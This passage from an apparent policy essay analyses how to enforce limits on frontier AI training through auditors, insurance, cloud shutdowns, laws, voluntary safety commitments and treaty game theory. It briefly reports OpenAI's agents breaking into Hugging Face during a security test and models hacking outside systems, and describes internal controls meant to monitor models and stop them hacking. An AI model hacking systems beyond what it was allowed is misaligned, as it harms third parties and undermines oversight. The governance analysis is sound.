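The auditor also needs to be independent of the companies that pay for its work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. The signatories could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body choose the auditor. But qualified auditors may be scarce. A 2025 draft of California's AI safety law would have delayed one of its requirements until 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according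 to an analysis for the California Assembly.

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to inspect the company it insures. It could insure only companies that keep the agreement, and raise premiums or cancel cover after a breach. This pressure is usually slow, because insurers mostly change their terms at renewal, and it works only on companies that need the insurance. Under US nuclear law, if damage from an accident exceeds the reactor owner's own insurance, all reactor owners have to contribute to a shared pool, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others operate. AI developers could form a similar pool.

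Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could stop a forbidden training run within hours by cutting off the violator. Their rental contracts would have to allow this when the auditor reported a breach. The shutdown should cover only the chips used for training, since closing the whole account would also cut off hospitals and businesses that use the developer's existing models.

Suppliers of computing power may be reluctant to cut off a developer that breaks an agreement. They would lose income from a large customer, and some have other ties to the developers. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also competes with it. Some developers also own data centres, where no supplier can cut them off.

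A law could require suppliers to take part. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to write procedures for dealing with customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

### What code can enforce

A smart contract can also hold deposits. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can release digital money automatically under conditions that the parties wrote in advance. Once the auditor had reported a breach, there would be no escrow agent who could delay the payment or give in to pressure from the violator.

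However, the program still needs the auditor's report. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues designed, the program that enforced the contract had a record of every move. A smart contract has no such record of what happens in a data centre. It could transfer \$36 billion in seconds but could not detect whether a cluster of chips was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A company could also falsify the report by bribing the auditor or tampering with a sensor.

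A smart contract also can't collect more than a company has deposited, even if the deposit is too small to cover the penalty. The board game's program, by contrast, could cut a defaulting player's score to zero.

Mistakes in the code can be expensive too. In 2016 an attacker exploited an error in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took digital money worth more than \$50 million. Most of the people running Ethereum then agreed to change its software to return the money, which showed that people can override automatic enforcement if enough of them want to. An AI agreement would be safer if the program froze the deposit immediately and a panel had a few weeks to correct errors before the money moved.

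### The laws that already exist

Governments can act without a complaint from a signatory, and the rule against penalties in contracts does not apply to fines set by law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has its AI Act. The table below compares the fines under three of these laws with Anthropic's revenue, which the company reported as \$17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about \$128,000 a minute.

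| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State attorney general | \$1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | State attorney general | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations | 8 to 23 minutes |
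| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect models from theft | European Commission | 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models, but SB 53 could help enforce an agreement that does. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own safety framework. If every signatory wrote the agreed training limit into its framework, California's attorney general could sue any company that exceeded it, even if the other signatories did nothing. However, a company could still rewrite its framework, and the fines are small. Even if a court counted each day of a six-month training run as a separate violation, they would total only about \$180 million.

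Legislators considered much larger fines. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have set them at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost \$1 billion in computing, the fines could have reached \$100 million and then \$300 million. Legislators also cut the maximum fine in SB 53 itself from \$10 million to \$1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, defines a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage, which is a thousand times the maximum fine.

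The law's coverage has also proved too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

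California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the break-in. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A public enforcer can therefore act even when SB 53 does not apply, but four months is a long time if a forbidden model is already being used to help build its successor. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere.

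The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can investigate on its own initiative, after a complaint from a business that builds on the model, or after a warning from a panel of scientists. At Anthropic's current revenue, the maximum fine would be about \$2 billion, which is large but far below the \$36 billion deposit in the example above. The power to keep a model off the European market may matter more, though it is less useful against a company that keeps its new model private and uses it to speed up its own research.

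### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Amodei published an outline for US legislation on 30 November 2026. Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.

- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

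- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.

- A new model with much greater capabilities could not help to build later models until a waiting period had passed.

- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training would fill a large gap in existing US law, because it could stop a dangerous project before anyone was harmed. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Officials would need emergency powers within that process, since a company could finish a training run before the hearings ended.

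The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself too quickly. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Even if training the next model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would allow about 26. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. One would also expect it in a social dilemma, where a company may be willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

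David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If testing cost \$50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half that of a start-up with \$100 million in annual revenue.

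Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, sets requirements according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But an exemption has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

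The waiting period would slow the companies with the most capable models and give others time to catch up, so the charge of regulatory capture does not fit it well. Sacks's concern applies more to the testing rules, because the largest companies have the most expertise and would probably have the most influence over what the tests require. Keeping them from choosing the testers or writing the tests would help.

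### What a law can do that a contract cannot

Unlike a contract, which binds only the companies that sign it, a law binds every developer in the country, including start-ups founded after it takes effect. Amodei argues that one defecting company is enough to endanger the public, and that only a legal mandate can ensure everyone complies.

The companies also cannot cancel a law by agreeing among themselves, as they could with a contract. But they can lobby to weaken it, a later legislature can repeal it, and officials can choose not to enforce it. The government may not want such a law at all. In September, Sacks held that safety was the developers' own responsibility, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

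A federal law could leave less enforcement than before if it replaced state laws with weaker rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. If federal law overrode state laws instead, California's attorney general might lose the power to enforce a developer's safety framework before a federal enforcer was ready to take over.

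By early December, Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Unless Congress can override a veto, companies that want a binding limit on training will have to enforce it through deposits, auditors and the limited powers of the states.

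## Judging commitments that the signatory can rewrite

Until a law or contract limits them, AI companies are bound only by what they have promised in public. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no one can compel it to keep and that it may revise. Leading developers have published many since 2023. Six questions help to judge how much one of them is worth:

- What exactly does the company promise, and by when?
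- Who decides whether it has broken the promise?
- What does a breach cost it?
- Who may change the text?
- How much notice do they have to give?
- Can a change take effect just before the promise would start to restrict the company?

If the answer to the last question is yes, a company can keep every promise in its current text and never have to give anything up.

### Why a free exit leaves the payoffs unchanged

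In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting, so a fine $\theta$ of 1.5 makes cooperation the better choice. Now suppose the player may cancel its promise at any time at a cost of $c$. A player that wants to defect will either pay the fine or cancel first, whichever is cheaper. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if

$$\min(\theta, c) > 1.$$

If cancelling is free, $c$ is 0 and the payoffs are the same as with no promise, however large the fine.

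A company that withdraws a safety promise may lose recruits, staff or customers. Publicity and informed employees make these losses more likely, because people can only object to changes they know about. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, at least 200 employees receive its full risk reports. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it harder for the company to break the policy quietly, but it can still change the policy openly.

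Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a share prospectus, so the company has a reason to describe its safety policy accurately. Investors have less reason to object if the company weakens the policy, since that may raise profits. If a lead is worth \$60 billion, as in the earlier example, a company that wants to race will not be stopped by departures of staff and customers that cost it \$2 billion.

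Requiring a company to give notice before it leaves an agreement can remove its incentive to leave, as well as embarrass it. Suppose two companies have both paused, the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are monthly, and five months of the race remain. If company 1 resumes without warning and company 2 needs three months to restart, company 1 gets 0 for three months and −2 for two. Its total is −4, compared with −5 for staying, so it leaves. If company 1 had to give three months' notice, company 2 would be ready to restart when company 1 did. Company 1 would then get −1 for three months and −2 for two, a total of −7, so it would do better to stay.

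The notice period should therefore be about as long as rivals need to restart. Someone also has to catch a company that resumes without giving notice, and the company must not be able to delete the notice clause immediately.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The companies wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues come into force. Nobody had the job of deciding whether a company had complied, and there was no penalty for breaking a commitment.

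*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on publicly available evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they hadn't described publicly, but outsiders had no way to check.

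Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold and could raise it when a model came close to it.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they did. By late 2025 twelve had published one. The deadline got most of the companies to publish, but it did not ensure that the frameworks were thorough. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged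 from 8 to 35 percent.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The signatories had promised transparency but could withhold sensitive commercial information, and nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had complied. Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic had welcomed the companies' commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' plans.

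### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

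Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

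This follows the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player does worst by cooperating alone. But competition was already a risk in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a commitment it could not undo, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a reply, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

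Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Both sides have a point, since Anthropic used a power it had reserved in writing, but people had relied on spoken assurances that it would not. Anyone who plans to rely on a promise like this should read the amendment clause first.

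The change does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially. Seven months later, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above \$2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors, but the Trust cannot veto changes. Anthropic must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect without advance notice. The policy lists its changes, and Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most versions. California's SB 53 adds little here, because it gives developers up to 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and their reasons.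 Anthropic also handles its duties under that law in a separate document.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, and two of the revisions came very shortly before they mattered. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard for more dangerous models so that Anthropic no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk.

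Version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, narrowed the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Under the new wording, Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

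Both revisions may have been right. But when a signatory changes a rule a week before it applies, a competitor or regulator will find it hard to tell whether the signatory is correcting the rule or avoiding it.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold after all. Under the promise it dropped in February, it would have had to stop if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, it plans to log all its critical AI development and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on its progress. Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications". These plans may reduce the risk considerably, but none limits training.

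Anthropic has kept some promises that it could easily have changed. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains what the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that found ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this in October 2026, nearly three months early, and preserves the original wording for comparison. Meeting this goal, unlike pausing, did not require Anthropic to let competitors get ahead.

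### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In place of the unconditional pause, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

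Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a social dilemma is most dangerous. In other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also judges the evidence itself, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. OpenAI wrote when announcing the change that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions it set itself, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

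Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a careless competitor's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its own to 60 percent and still be the more protective of the two. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one's safeguards would become the standard that the others had to beat. Still, if a company states its exceptions in advance and has to announce when it uses one, outsiders can check whether it has kept to them.

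Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a looser condition. Google wrote in the 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google did not specify which developers, which measures or who would compare them, so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

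President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that developers of frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
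2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The board committee could make a real difference because, under the accord, internal safety warnings should reach directors who can overrule executives. Basu notes that the New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

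Under the four layers, each company runs its own controls and appoints its own committee, and no signatory gains a right to inspect or penalise another. This contradicts Trump's statement to reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories themselves wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and they had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

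Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher reports a deadline, a penalty or a procedure for changing the text. A company that never hired an auditor would therefore risk only criticism, and could say it still intended to.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could give auditors a common measure. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

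*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. But Amodei had committed the company to this before the accord, so it is weak evidence that the accord changed anyone's behaviour.

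### Why companies should be able to revise their promises

Companies wrote their first safety rules for systems that did not yet exist, and some of the rules were wrong. Anthropic originally planned to test its models thoroughly every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that the schedule led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. It also dropped an early trigger for stricter safeguards, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, because it decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not require those safeguards. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had been hard to design the right policies before AI's radical effects had appeared, so many safety advocates had concentrated on keeping options open.

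Requiring promises to be permanent also discourages companies from making them. Suppose a safety rule has a three in four chance of bringing a company a benefit of 1, and a one in four chance of turning out to be a mistake that loses it 5. A company that can never drop the rule expects to lose 0.5 and will not adopt it, but one that can drop a mistaken rule at once expects to gain 0.75.

Anthropic's argument about careless competitors also has merit. If a company's promise depends on what its rivals do, the company can keep it without giving them the lead. It is also more likely to keep such a promise, because it gives up less by doing so.

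None of this requires letting a company weaken its promises immediately and on its own authority. The company could tighten a rule at once but wait before loosening one, and apply the looser version only to models it has not begun to train. An outside body could waive the waiting period for urgent corrections. The table lists possible repairs to three of the weaker terms.

| Present term | What it allows | A firmer version |
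|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes changes on or before the day they take effect | A weaker rule with no notice | Weaker rules take effect 90 days after publication |
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a competitor's risky release | OpenAI decides whether the release justifies the change | A named evaluator first confirms the release and the effect on overall risk |
| Signatories of the accord should have an outside auditor | Indefinite delay | Each signatory publishes its auditor's first report by a fixed date |

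Companies might resist these versions because they make a promise harder to abandon, but that difficulty is what makes the promise valuable to everyone else.

### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI's growing role in AI research. Felstead quotes a passage in which the company says "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to verify what other companies were doing and its competitors near the frontier verifiably slowed or paused too.

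As worded, this statement is a forecast. In its scaling policy, Anthropic writes "we will delay" when it means to make a commitment. A company that expects to pause and later decides against it has not broken a promise. The statement also leaves open how long Anthropic would pause, which developers count as near the frontier and what would count as verification. Nobody has yet built the verification systems, so the statement does not restrict Anthropic today. Amodei made a similar forecast in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders could not tell whether that condition had been met.

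Delays that cost money are better evidence of what a company is willing to do. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off releasing its latest model for six weeks and limited its use by employees because the safeguards were not ready. Johnson reports that the delay could continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic alone will decide when the delay ends, and this delay does not show that the company would accept a much longer one.

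Even if every company sincerely made the same forecast, they might all continue to race. Suppose two companies each expect to pause once the other has verifiably paused. Both are racing now, so neither condition is met, and both can keep racing indefinitely without making either statement false.

One company could break the deadlock by going first. Suppose the monthly payoffs are the same as before, with a year to go, and company 1 pauses and gives company 2 until the end of the second month to follow. If company 2 pauses from the second month on, company 1 loses 1 in the first month compared with racing and gains 1 in each of the other 11, so it ends up 10 ahead. If company 2 never follows, company 1 gives up after two months, having lost 2. Going first is therefore worthwhile if company 1 thinks the chance that company 2 will follow is above one sixth. A company would need much more confidence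 if falling two months behind could make it lose the race.

With more than two companies, a pause by one may not lead any of the others to pause. If there are five and each is waiting for all the others, a pause by one still leaves each of the other four with three competitors who are racing, so none of them follows.

In practice, Anthropic is waiting for other developers, OpenAI for governments, and the US government for China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, a day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. The US Treasury objected to a pause because China would not join one.

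The companies could avoid this by making each promise depend on what the others have signed instead of what the others have already done, as the matching programs described earlier do. Each developer would sign the same text, beginning "we will pause", and leave it with an independent evaluator. Once the evaluator had every signature, it would announce a date for all the pauses to begin. No company would have to go first, and a week-long trial could test the verification before anyone relied on it. Because each company's restraint would depend on its competitors', the companies would need legal protection before signing.

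A company can prepare without waiting for that protection. It could let inspectors practise confirming that its training clusters have stopped, for example during maintenance, and publish how well the checks worked. This would carry little antitrust risk because it would not limit what the company sells.

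## Making an agreement between states hold without a court above them

A limit that covers foreign AI developers as well as domestic ones needs an agreement between governments. No court could make the United States or China keep it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its authority, and both countries can veto enforcement of its judgments in the UN Security Council. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for attacks that included mining its harbours. The United States refused to pay and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

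A treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because the others' reactions to a breach would leave that party worse off. The simplest reaction is to stop cooperating. If one state exceeds a limit on training, the other resumes training.

### How soon a breach has to come to light

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. Both cooperate until one defects, and from then on both defect for good. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next period relative to the current one. A player that always cooperates gets −1 in every period, which is worth $-1/(1-\delta)$. A player that defects from the start gets 0 in the first period and −2 in every later one, which is worth $-2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if $\delta \geq 1/2$.

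If the other player needs $L$ periods to notice a breach and respond, the defector gets 0 for $L$ periods before the payoff falls to −2. The condition becomes

$$\frac{-1}{1-\delta} \geq \frac{-2\delta^L}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^L \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, the left-hand side is about 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven. If a period is a month, the other state has to find the breach and resume its own training within six months.

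The weight $\delta$ also has to include the chance that there will be a next period. If each period has a 10 percent chance of being the last, a weight of 0.9 falls to 0.81, and the other side has only three periods to respond. A leader who expects to leave office soon may give the future less weight than the country would.

Repeated interaction supports cooperation best when the parties stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues found that it produced much less cooperation among language models when their partners kept changing. The United States and China have to keep dealing with each other, so this problem should matter less for an agreement between them.

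### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

If the players carry out the threat to defect forever after a breach, each gets −2 in every period, although they could return to −1 by forgiving each other. This weakens the threat, because a player that expects forgiveness has little reason not to defect.

A country that punishes a polluter by polluting more also harms itself and every country that kept its promise, so the parties may agree to drop the punishment. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that are renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not agree to drop the punishment once it was due. He found that such treaties can do little if many countries share the resource. An AI agreement has an advantage because only a few countries can train the most capable models.

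Two players can solve the problem by making the violator do penance. For one period, the violator cooperates while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by forgiving, so it prefers the penance. The violator gets −3 instead of −1. By breaking the agreement, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. Refusing the penance changes its payoffs by the same amounts, because the penance is still due in the next period. Neither is worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least one half, the same condition as before.

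As penance for breaching an AI treaty, the violator would pause training while the other side continued. The longer a breach goes unnoticed, the longer the pause has to last. At $\delta = 0.9$, a three-period breach requires a two-period pause.

### Agreeing on the terms

States also have to decide which agreement to enforce. In Fearon's (1998) model, from *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, two states first hold out for the terms they prefer, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which it takes time to detect a breach.

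Fearon showed that unequal terms are usually harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal has less to lose if the agreement collapses. Suppose mutual cooperation brings one player −0.5 and the other −1.5, instead of −1 each. The second player keeps the agreement only if $\delta^L$ is at least 0.75. At $\delta = 0.9$, this gives its partner two periods to respond, compared with six under equal terms. A country that gives up a lead by slowing down could be in this position, so paying it to sign may help the treaty as much as faster inspections would.

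Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, they reach agreement within a year 63 percent of the time in the slowest equilibrium. His formula gives 39 percent if they discount by only 5 percent. The same reasoning suggests that governments will settle sooner if they believe slowing AI would help only in the next few years.

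States generally keep the treaties they sign, but Fearon warns against reading too much into this. States bargain seriously when they expect they can enforce the result, and they tend to avoid deeper commitments. Good compliance with modest treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a strict limit on AI.

### If a breach could win the race outright

Retaliation, like a fine, may not deter a state that expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement. Such a lead might let the state disable its rival's weapons or stay ahead permanently.

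Suppose an undetected breach has a probability $w$ of producing such a lead, after which the winner gets 0 in every period. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes

$$(1-w)\,\delta^L \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $w$ is above one half, no amount of patience is enough to make an agreement hold, even if the other side responds after a single period. The table shows the longest delay, in periods, at which an agreement still holds.

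| Situation | $\delta = 0.8$ | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| One party gets −1.5 from cooperating | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Each period has a 10 percent chance of being the last | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A breach has a 25 percent chance of producing a decisive lead | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The winner could promise in advance not to abuse its lead, but nobody could enforce that promise. This is why Fearon describes the general fear that a partner's gains will turn into military power as a commitment problem.

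Many people doubt that AI will produce a decisive lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A state with missile submarines might be able to retaliate even against a much more capable opponent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt new technology slowly, which gives rivals time to catch up. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. That could change if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead might then grow.

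The treaty's designers should plan for a decisive lead either way, because governments that believe in one will act on that belief.

### The Montreal Protocol: a penalty that members were glad to impose

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It bars members from trading CFCs with non-members. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* contrasts this rule with the voluntary promises governments make at climate conferences. Each country that joined shrank the market for those still outside. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, this created a tipping point that all but forced the remaining countries to join.

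India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it planned to make more CFCs. Wealthy countries agreed to share technology and pay part of poorer countries' costs, and India joined in 1992. The payments worked like the signing transfer from the fishery to the factory.

The members had little reason to waive the trade ban, since their own chemical companies were selling the replacements. Trade penalties do not always work so well. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo against countries that stay out of a climate agreement and found that it could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differ.

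Other chemicals could do the same job as CFCs, but there may be no safe replacement for the advantage a more capable AI model brings. CFCs also leave traces in the air that other countries can measure, while secret AI training does not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

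### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspections and a way out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

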